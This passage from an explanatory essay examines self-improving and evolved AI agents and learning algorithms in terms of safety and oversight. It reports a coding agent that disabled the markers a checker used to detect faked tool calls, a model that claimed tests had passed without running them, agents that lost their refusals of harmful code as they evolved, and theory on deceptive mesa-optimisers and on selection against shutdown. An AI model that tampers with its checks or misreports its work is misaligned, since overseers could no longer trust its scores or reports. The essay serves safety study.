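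Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in Python software, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents made the kind of improvements a human engineer might make. One replaced a specific piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, and others made several attempts at a problem and used a second model to choose the best.

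The archive helped the DGM find better agents. The line leading to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored below their parents, and a search that discarded every lower-scoring agent would have lost them. A version of the DGM that always built on its latest agent did worse, as did one in which the original agent wrote all the changes. Most of this work used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models need less elaborate surrounding code on current benchmarks, so the gains may not be as large with them.

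### A perfect score for the wrong reason

Zhang and colleagues also tried using the DGM to fix a safety problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one example, it wrote that six software tests had passed when it had run none of them.

To measure this, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers into the record whenever a tool actually ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each new agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and received up to 2 points, with full marks for making no false reports and using real tools throughout. The agents had instructions not to change the markers and could not see the code that checked for them.

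After 150 rounds, two agents stood out. One scored 1.67 and had made real progress. Its lineage had first improved the records of tool use, then tried measures such as deleting false reports from the output. The other reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the markers, so the checker found no imitation markers in the text and recorded that the problem was gone.

This is reward tampering in the strict sense, since the edit disabled part of the process that produced the score. It doesn't show that the agent intended to cheat, because the edit replaced the markers with a more structured record, which a programmer might do to tidy the code. Selection would have favoured the edit whether it was a deliberate trick or a careless improvement, so proving that an agent doesn't intend to deceive would not rule out this kind of failure.

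Zhang and colleagues found such gaming more often when the agents could see the checking code, though they give no rates. Hiding the checks is therefore worthwhile, but they were hidden in the run that produced the perfect score, and the agent could still change the records that the checker read. It would be safer to produce those records outside the agent's code, so that no edit could affect them.

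### Evolving the procedure that makes the changes

In the DGM, people wrote the procedure an agent uses to turn its test results into a proposed change, and they designed it for coding. A successor, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), removes this restriction. It combines two agents in a single program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites both the task agent and itself.

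They tested hyperagents on coding, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. In the robot tests, the agents practised writing rewards for walking forward and then had to write a reward for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The evolved agents almost always wrote rewards that taught the robot to jump, while agents from a version of the DGM that people had adapted to the task often wrote rewards that only taught it to stand tall.

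The best hyperagents correctly predicted the decision for 71% of unseen papers, compared with 63% for an existing human-designed system. The starting agent scored 0% only because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the improvement came from learning to use that format.

More importantly, the hyperagents learned something general about making improvements. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on papers and robots and had them produce graders for mathematics. With its meta agent held fixed, a transferred hyperagent produced a grader that scored 0.63 within 50 rounds, while the original hyperagent typically produced nothing that worked. Transferring the meta agent alone gave almost the same result. The hyperagents had also built tools for tracking scores and a file of notes for their successors, without being told to. In one case, the program detected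 that it was accepting 99% of papers and corrected the bias.

This is not yet evidence of runaway self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents keep rewriting their meta agents for 200 rounds. Those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

In the main experiments, the agents also couldn't change how parents were chosen or how the scoring worked. In a side experiment, they could rewrite the rule for choosing parents. In every run they added a bonus for lines that the search had tried less often, much like the one in MC-AIXI-CTW's tree search. Their rules did somewhat better than random choice and somewhat worse than the human-written rule, but neither difference was significant. No experiment gave the agents control of the scoring, which would have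 let them decide what counts as an improvement.

### Whether the gains are real

Even if no agent cheats, a search tends to pick an agent that its test overrates, just as a planner tends to pick a plan that its model overrates. Suppose a search produces 100 equally good variants, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 5 points, roughly as it would if each variant had a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. On average, the highest score will be about 12.5 points above the variants' true ability, so the search would report a large improvement even though the agents had not improved.

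If the variants differ in true ability, part of the winner's lead is real. When true ability and chance each have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner will on average score 17.7 points above the typical variant but be only 8.9 points better. The remedy is to test the winner once on tasks that were not used to choose it.

The results on Polyglot show such a gap. Both projects used a small set of tasks to guide the search and then tested the best agent on the full benchmark, most of which the search had not used.

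| System | Tasks that guided the search | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 14.0% → 38.0% | 14.2% → 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | 14.0% → 34.0% | 8.4% → 26.7% |

The DGM's gain fell by nearly a third, from 24 points to 16.5, while the hyperagents' gain fell only from 20 points to 18.3. Luck and over-specialisation could each explain part of the difference, but most of the improvement was real in both cases. Some of the DGM's gains also transferred to a different benchmark. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, while the best agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up only slightly from the starting agent's 20%.

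An evolved agent has also used many more attempts than the agent it started from. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, therefore recommend comparing evolved and unchanged agents on new tasks under the same conditions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made a stricter comparison than most by giving several methods the same budget of five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The methods either evolved the harness (the code around the model) or kept it fixed and had the model make five attempts.

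Without access to the benchmark's tests, the evolved harness scored 67.4% on average, slightly below the 68.2% of the harness it started from. Making five attempts and letting the model choose the best gave 72.3%. With access to the tests, the evolved harness reached 69.7% and repeated attempts reached 82.0%, though this comparison favours repeated attempts because the tests show which ones succeeded. Wang and colleagues also found that the evolved harnesses generalised poorly to separate tasks. The exception was long games. Adapting the harness to each game in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, improved scores by 80% over repeatedly revising the attempt with a fixed harness.

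Other results from 2026 are more favourable. *HarnessBank* (2026) tested each winner once on unseen tasks and found six statistically significant gains. It also found that scores during evolution did not predict which search method would do best on the final test, as one would expect if luck played a large part in those scores. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), agents evolved on 60 Polyglot tasks also did better on two other sets of software problems.

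*DarwinX* (2026) describes a harness that evolved on 94 tasks and then raised the number of successes on 41 new ones from 25 to 28. This is weak evidence by itself. If evolution had made no difference and the two versions disagreed on three tasks, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three favoured the evolved version. A second language model also gained three tasks, which strengthens the evidence slightly, although it was tested on the same tasks.

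These results suggest that evolved agents often keep part of their gains on similar tasks, and that the score from the search poorly predicts how much they keep. This matters for safety because a developer who trusts that score may give an agent work it can't do reliably.

### What a line of agents preserves

Goal stability in AIXI or MuZero concerns a single agent over time, but in the DGM it depends on what each agent passes to its children. The benchmark used for selection and the language model stay the same throughout a run, while the instructions, tools and working methods can all change. The agents can therefore drift in any respect that the benchmark doesn't measure, much as natural selection for reproduction produced people who want other things.

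Everitt and colleagues' theorem about goal preservation gives no protection here, because it covers only agents that decide whether to adopt a change. A DGM agent writes the change, but the fixed program around it determines whether to keep the resulting child agent. If a careful parent produces a reckless child with a higher score, the search will favour the child.

The same arrangement makes the family easier to correct than a realistic planner. Developers can change the benchmark without any agent's agreement, and the search then favours agents that do well on the new one. A parent could still try to influence its descendants through the edits it writes. So far the DGM's developers have seen no sign of malicious behaviour in the agents they generated.

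Agents can drift away from safe behavior without any malicious intent. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of breaking a safeguard that the benchmark doesn't test, such as a rule against running unfamiliar code. Over 50 successive changes, the chance that the safeguard breaks is about 39%. If the safeguard also slows the agent down, agents without it will score better and the search will remove it sooner.

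*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of loss. Most of the agents it tested updated themselves from experience and did not compete in a population, so the experiments are better evidence about drift than about selection. In one test, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of SWE-bench and wrote down strategies that had helped. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the test and 54.4% with the strategies in its instructions. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

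Notes about ordinary programming were enough to change how the model responded to harmful requests, even though nobody had changed its weights or given it harmful examples. Freezing a model's weights is therefore a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Hyperagents also pass notes to their successors, so the same test would be worth running on them.

When models did update their own weights, they showed similar losses in safety. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on problems the models themselves had generated, and all of them became less safe. In two models checked every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps, so no single update would have looked alarming. A computer-use agent lost its caution about phishing sites and began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused.

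An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory linked certain actions with good ratings. A customer-service agent, for example, might see that refunds had pleased customers and offer one to somebody who hadn't asked. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with the best record over the one that served the user or the business. The researchers wrote the memories to make this choice tempting, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents would make it in normal use.

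Developers could include refusals and other safeguards in the score so that the search selects for them, but this would also give agents something new to game. In the experiment on false reports, an attempt to select for honesty produced one partial solution and one agent that disabled the measurement. A separate safety test that developers run only on the finalists would be harder to game, as long as they do not keep evolving failed candidates until one passes.

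People who supply the benchmark also have power over the agents. Roesner and Kohno (2026) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that a contaminated benchmark can give some self-modifying agents insecure behavior that often survives later evolution on clean tasks.

### What overseers can see and stop

Unlike ordinary training, the DGM gives overseers an archive that records every change in readable code, along with the parent that made it and the resulting score. When the researchers saw a perfect score for eliminating false reports, they could look at the change that produced it and see that the markers were missing. If the score had come from training a neural network, they would have had to examine millions of altered weights.

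Reviewers also need to read only the changes in an agent's own line, since it inherits no others. The agent that removed the markers was two modifications from the start. If a search produced 10,000 agents and the best had 50 ancestors, a careful reviewer could read those 50 changes in a week or two. If one contained a flaw, developers could use the archive to find which other agents had inherited it and restart the search from an earlier version.

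Reviewing changes works only if the reviewer can recognise a harmful one. The edit that removed the markers looked like tidying, so the reviewer needed to know what the markers were for to see the harm. The strategies that weakened the Qwen agent's refusals came from ordinary software work, and reading them might not have revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated changes could make the code too complicated to understand, and that self-modifying systems could eventually evolve faster than people can audit them. The DGM already evaluates each change without waiting for human approval.

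The sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted running time and network access, limits the damage an agent can do outside its tests but doesn't protect anything inside. GenProg's candidate deleted answer files it could reach during its test, so a sandbox containing both the program and the answers would not have stopped it. Developers also need to keep the scoring code, the correct answers and the records of what happened beyond the agent's reach. In the *Hyperagents* experiments, the agents could not see the final test tasks, but Zhang and colleagues note that the agents could still game the tasks used during evolution.

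People can stop these searches by ending the program that selects and runs the agents. The agents have had little reason to interfere, because their scores depended on coding and similar tasks. Neither project tested whether an agent would accept shutdown while it was working. If running for longer led to higher scores, selection could favour agents that avoided interruptions, even if none of them understood why this helped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions of the DGM include a component that agents cannot modify and that can halt the rest of the system.

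### Natural selection or breeding

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution will shape AI even if nobody uses an evolutionary algorithm. AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection, since developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones and abandon those that do badly. Because companies and armed forces are competing, he expects the versions that spread to be those that gain influence, deceive when it helps them and make themselves hard to remove. He calls such systems selfish, meaning they promote their own spread at people's expense, whether or not they have feelings.

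Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that this kind of selection resembles breeding more than natural selection. Wolves competed for food and mates, but people chose which dogs to breed and often chose the friendly ones. Developers similarly decide which AI systems to copy, and they can choose obedient and harmless ones. Selfishness evolves when it helps an organism reproduce, but a selfish AI leaves no descendants if its developers delete it. Boudry and Friederich accept that the danger would be grave if AI systems began to reproduce and compete without human supervision.

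The reply is convincing about who controls reproduction today. A DGM agent can't spread by being selfish, because it has no descendants unless the outer program selects it. The search does require every agent to keep its ability to edit code, and so to produce offspring, but an agent gains nothing by producing them on its own initiative. Hendrycks's argument therefore needs a further step, in which competition leads developers to favour selfish traits or to lose control of copying.

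Breeding is less reassuring when an automatic score replaces the breeder. A dog breeder lives with the animals and notices if one bites. The DGM's main score measured only whether an agent solved coding problems, so it gave docile agents no advantage over reckless ones. Even attentive breeders get traits they didn't want, such as breathing problems in flat-faced dogs. The tic-tac-toe player and the GenProg candidate both came from directed breeding and exploited the tests used to select them.

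Ofria's organisms are the most useful case for this dispute because they were subject to both kinds of selection. They competed to replicate, as in nature, while a person removed the ones with a trait he did not want. For a time, competition outweighed his selection because he tested the organisms outside their ordinary environment. He regained control by measuring their behaviour in that environment and comparing them with their ancestors. Developers who want to breed safe AI systems would need to do the same after deployment, but a company that expected a rival to release its system first would be tempted to skip these checks.

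## Searching for the learning algorithm itself

Hyperagents can rewrite the procedure they use to improve themselves, but people wrote the training algorithm behind the language model inside them. A search could also look for that algorithm. Natural selection did something similar when it produced animals that learn. Mutation and selection changed their genomes over many generations, and each animal learned from its own experience.

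The genome is too small to hold what an adult knows. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) puts the genome at under a gigabyte, while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses, or at least 12,500 for each bit of genome. He later accepted that synapse count is a poor measure of stored information, but he still thinks people learn almost all their knowledge within a lifetime.

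The genome shapes that learning by supplying inductive biases, which make some patterns easier to learn than others, and innate drives such as hunger, which make some experiences pleasant or painful. Goals, such as wanting to open a restaurant, come later.

Designers who search for a learner are therefore two steps away from the finished system's goals. Suppose engineers evolve a learner for the office robot and score each candidate on how clean its floors are after a month. The winner might have an innate preference for smooth, uniform surfaces, because that preference helps it notice dirt. After a year in the office, the robot might conclude that the carpets should be removed because they aren't smooth.

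### How a search can produce a different goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when a search finds a system that itself searches. The paper calls a system an optimiser if the system searches possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because the person who designed it did all the searching. The definition depends on what happens inside a system, so its behaviour alone can't settle whether it is an optimiser.

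"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the outer search the base optimiser, and an inner system that also optimises a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* is Greek for "below"). In the paper's main example, natural selection is the base optimiser. Plants follow routines that selection favoured, while people compare plans and choose among them. Choosing among plans allowed people to do things with no precedent in evolution, such as building computers, and to decide not to have children, which scores very badly by natural selection's standard.

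An inner search is not always worth having. Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, for example. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show when it pays. Suppose the robot will work in N offices that each need a completely different cleaning routine. Measure searching in bits, where each bit halves the number of routines left to consider. The outer search has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a robot that does x bits of searching for itself in whichever office it finds itself, and it divides the rest among the offices. Each office then gets

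(P − f(x))/N + x

bits of searching. With the made-up values P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², the best choice of x depends heavily on the number of offices.

| Offices | Best x | Bits per office | Bits per office with no inner search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

With ten offices, the robot does about 0.5% of the searching itself, and with a thousand it does all of it. Real offices have a lot in common, so the model overestimates the effect, and Hubinger and colleagues say it makes many questionable assumptions. But it explains why developers who want a system to cope with many unfamiliar situations might get an inner search they didn't intend.

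The inner system's goal can differ from the designers' score because the outer search judges only behaviour. If θ stands for the inner system's settings, π_θ for the policy it adopts and E for an expected value, the search picks

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_outer(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_inner(π | θ)].

O_outer is the designers' score, and O_inner is the goal that the inner system uses to choose its policy. The formula does not compare the two, so the search accepts any inner goal that leads to a good score in training.

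Hubinger and colleagues also use a cleaning robot as an example, and they describe three wrong goals that would all produce clean floors in training:

- A robot that wants to sweep dusty floors would scatter the dust again so that it could go on sweeping.
- A robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner would vacuum the soil out of a potted plant.
- A robot that wants there to be less stuff in the world, and wrongly believes that the dirt it collects ceases to exist, would stop cleaning when it learned the truth.

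The last robot is the most awkward for testers because it behaves well only while its world model is wrong, so improving that model would make it worse at its job.

Wrong goals can also be faster to compute or need shorter programs than the right one. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than disliking pain. The genome would also have had to describe DNA, since early humans could not learn about it from anything they saw or heard. A search that favours short or fast programs may therefore favour proxies like avoiding pain over the goal itself.

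Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which the inner optimiser understands the designers' objective but pursues it only to further its own. Such a system would pass an inspection deliberately, unlike Ofria's digital organisms, which passed one without any concept of what an inspection was.

All of this was theory in 2019. Hubinger and colleagues said that machine learning systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers and that nobody knew whether later ones would. They used natural selection as an evocative analogy but did not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny. The CoinRun agents have since shown that a system can competently pursue the wrong goal, but an agent can do that without any inner search.

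One suggested remedy favours planners such as MuZero. If people write the search procedure by hand and train a separate component to predict reward, training selects for accurate predictions, even where an inaccurate one would happen to produce good behaviour. The reward predictor can still be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "meta-optimisation" for the case where designers deliberately search for a learning algorithm, and set that case aside. The designers then expect to get an optimiser, but they still can't choose its goal directly if the search also determines what the learner finds rewarding.

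### Is evolution the right comparison?

Byrnes doubts that people will build AGI the way natural selection built the brain. He says the comparison holds only if an automated outer search finds an inner algorithm, the search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is an AGI without further help from the search. He thinks AGI could easily meet two of these conditions but probably not all three. For example, developers might use a search only to tune the number of layers in an algorithm they understand, or the training algorithm might have to keep running while the AGI works.

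He prefers to compare the genome with the code that engineers write, and a person's lifetime of learning with a training run. Natural selection has no counterpart in this comparison because engineers design the code themselves. There is some historical support for this approach, since people who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics rather than running an evolutionary search over simulated wings.

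Byrnes also argues that automated design works best for algorithms that need little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. It is less suited to finding a learning algorithm, which may run for weeks on a supercomputer and works by fairly simple principles.

The running time matters because a search has to test its candidates. If an early AGI needs a month to learn enough to be worth testing, a search could complete 120 generations in ten years. If it tested 1,000 candidates at a time and kept the best, each generation would supply about ten bits of information, or 1,200 bits altogether. That is more than the dozens of bits Byrnes had in mind, but far less than the gigabytes of experience used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player. He expects that programmers would lose patience, look at the results and fix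 the algorithm themselves. They could save time by passing knowledge from one version to the next, but they would then have to design how the system stores its knowledge, which is a large part of designing an AGI.

A search might instead find a system that starts with a great deal of knowledge and can keep adding to it. Byrnes considers this possibility the weakest point in his argument but sees two obstacles to it. The more a system knows at the start, the less its training rewards it for learning. Developers would also have to solve the same problem twice, because both the outer algorithm and the inner one would need to build an understanding of the world.

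His last argument is that a learning algorithm found by search inside a neural network would run slowly, because it has to do everything with the network's operations, mostly matrix multiplication. To sort a list, for example, it must imitate sorting with matrices, which is much slower than running an ordinary sorting program. A team that understood the algorithm could write it efficiently.

Other critics accept that an outer search may matter but deny that we can learn much from evolution about the goals the search would produce. Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, so someone who never thinks about genetic fitness can't come to value it. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, adds that selection acts only on traits that vary. No early human had the concept of genetic fitness, so none could have valued it more than another, and natural selection couldn't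 favour those who did. If this is right, the fact that people don't pursue genetic fitness is weak evidence about an AI system that does have a concept of what its designers want.

Pope recommends studying how individual people acquire their values. Training changes an AI system's internal workings directly, as experience changes a brain, whereas natural selection shaped the brain only through the genome. There are also billions of people to study, but our species evolved only once. He suggested that about 60% of our evidence on this question should come from human learning and 4% from evolution, though he has since shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

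The evidence from humans is encouraging in some ways. A person who grew up loving dogs rarely wants a future without them. People also don't simply pursue whatever rewards them. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed a member of their family.

A commenter objected that a snake with human-level intelligence, raised among people, would not end up with human values. Pope agreed, because the snake's innate rewards would be different. He explained that his 4% measured how useful evolution is for predicting AI, not how much it contributed to human values. Natural selection shaped both the learning process and the innate rewards, but a machine search could be given control of only one of them.

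Pope also rejects evolution as evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI system's general abilities that its alignment doesn't keep up with. He attributes the jump in human abilities to the easing of a specific bottleneck: most animals lose nearly everything they have learned when they die. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning steps in a 20-year generation, after which natural selection makes one small change to the genome. Once people could use culture to pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge accumulated roughly 100,000 times faster than natural selection could supply it.

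AI developers don't normally throw away billions of steps of learning to make one change to the learner. Pope therefore expects no jump from this cause, though he thinks a fast rise in capabilities could still come from AI systems that do AI research or seek out their own training data. One reply is that human culture already exists this time, so a new learning algorithm that could make full use of it might skip the centuries people needed to build it.

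### Learning algorithms that searches have found

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve complete machine learning algorithms from empty programs. Each program has three parts: one prepares its memory, one makes a prediction, and one adjusts the memory after receiving the correct answer. The search could fill these parts with operations chosen from 65 mathematical operations typically learned by the end of high school. It had no ready-made machine learning components and no operation for calculating derivatives.

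At each step, the search typically draws ten programs at random from its population and copies the best. It usually changes the copy by adding or removing an instruction, scrambling a whole part, or altering one input or output. It then adds the new program to the population and removes the oldest one.

Only about one random program in 10 million did better than a standard method, even for simple linear data and a restricted set of operations. Evolution found such programs about five times as efficiently as random search, and its advantage grew on harder problems.

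In one experiment, where programs had to reproduce the answers of a hidden neural network, the number of tasks affected what kind of program evolved. A search on a single task produced a program with the hidden network's weights written into it. When the search used as many as 100 tasks, each needing different weights, it produced a program that learned them by backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Real and colleagues had made this discovery easier by limiting the search to operations that a two-layer network uses. The result fits Hubinger and colleagues' prediction that varied tasks shift work from the outer search to the inner system, although adjusting weights falls far short of planning towards a goal.

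The main experiment allowed many more operations and used pairs of image categories, such as two kinds of object from the CIFAR-10 collection. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs the search had not used. The researchers then tuned the best program and two hand-designed methods, using the same amount of computing for each, and tested them on several image collections.

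| Images | Logistic regression | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| Reduced ImageNet | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
| Fashion MNIST | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

These gains over simple methods are real but modest. The search could not produce algorithms that used convolution or batch normalisation, which the best image systems of the time relied on.

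In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) had proposed a far more ambitious method, an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn how to produce general AI. It would search for network architectures and learning algorithms, and generate the environments in which the learners develop. Clune contrasts this with the manual approach, in which people build AI themselves, and thinks either could succeed first. AutoML-Zero covers part of Clune's plan, since it searches for a model and a learning algorithm together, but people supplied its tasks.

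Searches have also produced reinforcement learning algorithms. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) described a method that finds an entire update rule, including what the agent predicts and how it learns from the prediction. Human designers normally make both choices, for example by having the agent learn a value function.

A larger version by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Their agents choose actions as usual and also make extra predictions with no assigned meaning. A separate neural network, the meta-network, uses the agent's predictions and rewards to determine the loss, the quantity that the agent reduces as it learns. The meta-network starts with random settings, so at first the agents learn nothing useful from it.

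A large population of agents then learns from the same meta-network, each in its own environment. The system estimates the agents' performance and calculates how to adjust the meta-network to improve it. This outer search follows a gradient rather than relying on random mutation. After many rounds, researchers can use the finished meta-network to train new agents elsewhere.

The researchers discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two unfamiliar collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the search to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three other games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The discovered rules matched or beat the leading methods on several of these benchmarks. They also worked for agents with many more parameters than those used in the search, and performance improved as the search covered more varied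 environments. Some of the agents' unlabelled outputs predicted large rewards, and others predicted how random the agent's choices would soon be.

Language models can run this kind of search too. According to *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves code with the help of language models, to find new learning algorithms for games with hidden information. The new algorithms beat the best existing ones and used mechanisms that people would not find intuitive. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complain in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that hardly anyone had compared the different search methods, so it is hard to say which works best.

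### How Byrnes's claims have held up

In 2021 Byrnes wrote that people, not automated searches, had invented every learning algorithm his readers had ever heard of. Two exceptions, AutoML-Zero and the first of the reinforcement learning results, date from 2020. Byrnes allowed that there might be exceptions, but said it was telling that none had led to state-of-the-art results, which was a fair description of AutoML-Zero. Later searches did produce state-of-the-art results, for a single component of a reinforcement learning algorithm and, in 2025, for a whole update rule.

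His three conditions are a better guide to what has changed.

| Condition | Natural selection | AutoML-Zero | Discovered reinforcement learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outer search finds an inner algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The search does most of the design | Yes | Largely, within a structure that people set | Partly, since people designed the agents around the rule |
| The inner algorithm is an AGI by itself | Yes, if human intelligence counts | No, it classifies images | No, but new agents can learn games from it without the search |

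Both machine searches also saved time by testing candidates at a small scale. AutoML-Zero shrank each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256, so each processor core could test thousands of programs a second. Oh and colleagues used smaller agents in the search than the ones they later trained. A search for an AGI's learning algorithm might likewise test candidates on small, quick problems and scale up only the winner. But small tests could miss properties that matter only in a system that learns for years, including whether its goals stay the same.

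In 2026 Byrnes made a narrower claim. He accepted that emulating animal evolution could produce AGI in theory, but thought it might take an absurd amount of computing. The recent results don't contradict this. AutoML-Zero's main experiment ran 10,000 processes, each on its own core, for about five days, or about 137 core-years. At the reported speeds, it would have gone through between 9 and 43 trillion programs. The algorithm it found beat a two-layer network by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10.

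Searches that start from human designs need much less computation. When Real and colleagues started from a working neural network and let evolution adapt it to new conditions, they used a tenth as many processes. The discovered reinforcement learning rule also depended on agents that people had designed. This evidence suggests that a search is more likely to supply one part of an AGI, such as its update rule, than to repeat all of evolution. That would not meet Byrnes's conditions, but overseers would still have to deal with a learning rule that nobody wrote.

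AutoML-Zero also supports Pope on the sharp left turn. In its main experiment, a candidate learned from 8,000 examples on each of up to ten tasks, so it took at most 80,000 learning steps before the search evaluated it. For natural selection, the ratio of learning steps to evaluations was about 15,000 times larger.

### What overseers lose, and what they keep

Because the learning rules were evolved rather than written by people, Real and colleagues had to work out afterwards what each part was for. They removed instructions that made no difference, looked for pieces of code that had evolved in several independent runs, and then deleted those pieces or transplanted them into simpler programs to see what changed, much as geneticists study genes.

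This worked for many features but not all. When the task had ten categories of image instead of two, 24 of 30 runs evolved programs that calculated their learning rate (how far each example changes the weights) from the average of their own weights. None of the 30 comparison runs did. The researchers know the pattern is real, but they don't know what causes it.

Some programs also relied on coincidences. A program might calculate a setting from an unrelated quantity that happened to have a suitable value on the tasks used in the search but would not on other tasks. Real and colleagues had to find these lines of code by hand and replace them.

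The best evolved program used different weights in testing than in training. It switched to the sum of all its past weights at the end of each prediction and switched back at the start of each learning step. Testing has no learning steps, so the program kept the summed weights throughout it. The trick is harmless and resembles a known way to improve accuracy, but it depends on the order in which the evaluator calls the program's parts. Someone who studied only the training phase would have misjudged how the finished program made its decisions.

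A rule stored in a neural network is even harder to read, which makes existing safety results difficult to apply. Orseau and Armstrong could work out how interruptions affect Q-learning and Sarsa because both algorithms consist of short equations. For Disco103, researchers would have to interrupt many agents and measure the effect. This experiment is feasible, but its result would hold only for environments similar to those tested.

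Overseers keep more control when people still write the reward function. In Oh and colleagues' system, the reward comes from the environment, so engineers can read it, correct it and train a new agent. Nobody could do this for humans, because natural selection produced our drives along with our ability to learn. Byrnes thought AI developers were unlikely to let a single search produce both the reward function and the learning algorithm, though he did not claim to know which arrangement would be safer.

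Even when engineers write the reward function by hand, the discovered learning rule determines how rewards change the agent's behaviour. Suppose the office robot's reward function subtracts 1,000 points for an injury, but its learning rule was discovered using games in which rewards were never so large. The rule might treat the penalty as noise, or react so strongly that the robot stops moving. Engineers could test the rule by training small agents with it, changing the reward halfway through and measuring how quickly the agents adapt. Running the same test on an agent with a familiar rule would show whether the discovered rule makes correction slower.

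Outsiders can run such tests themselves, because Oh and colleagues have released the settings of Disco103 and the code for discovering and evaluating rules. They also designed their system so that others could reproduce every part of a run exactly.

Developers can also restrict the search to learning algorithms that are easier to read. Researchers have searched for a single component within a framework with mathematical guarantees, studied the result, and written it as an ordinary formula. AlphaEvolve produces code, which people can at least inspect. Such restrictions may exclude some of the best learning rules, but they give overseers much more to examine.

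### Controlling a search that has no end point

The searches above stop when their designers have a good enough learner. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) consider open-ended search, which aims to produce new things indefinitely, as natural selection has done. Such a search might design network architectures, reinforcement learning algorithms or, most ambitiously, an AGI.

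Open-ended search is valuable because it produces things nobody expected, but this also makes it hard to control. Ecoffet and colleagues propose treating control as a research problem in its own right and asking whether people can steer a creative search productively and predictably. They suggest specific questions to start with and want researchers in artificial life, who have long studied open-ended evolution in software, to take part. Their proposal is a research agenda and does not include a tested method of control.

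*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that alignment is a different kind of problem for open-ended systems. Most alignment research assumes an objective that people have written down, but an open-ended system's objective can change throughout its lifetime. Constraints that worked early on may stop working, so people would have to keep revising them.

By that standard, the discovered reinforcement learning rule came from a fairly tame search, because people chose both the environments and the measure of success. Clune's proposal would let the search choose the environments too. Suppose such a system generated practice offices for the cleaning robot and found that robots learned fastest in offices with nobody in them. The reward function would still contain the engineers' original penalty for injuring people, but no robot would trigger it in training. To catch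 this, the engineers would have to check the offices as well as the reward function, and keep checking as long as the search produced new offices.

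## Where today's language-model agents fit

The most capable AI systems of 2026 belong to none of the three families. Developers train a neural network to predict human-written text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks, and sometimes run the result inside an evolutionary loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Researchers disagree about which part of this training will matter most for safety as the systems improve.

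### What each stage of training adds

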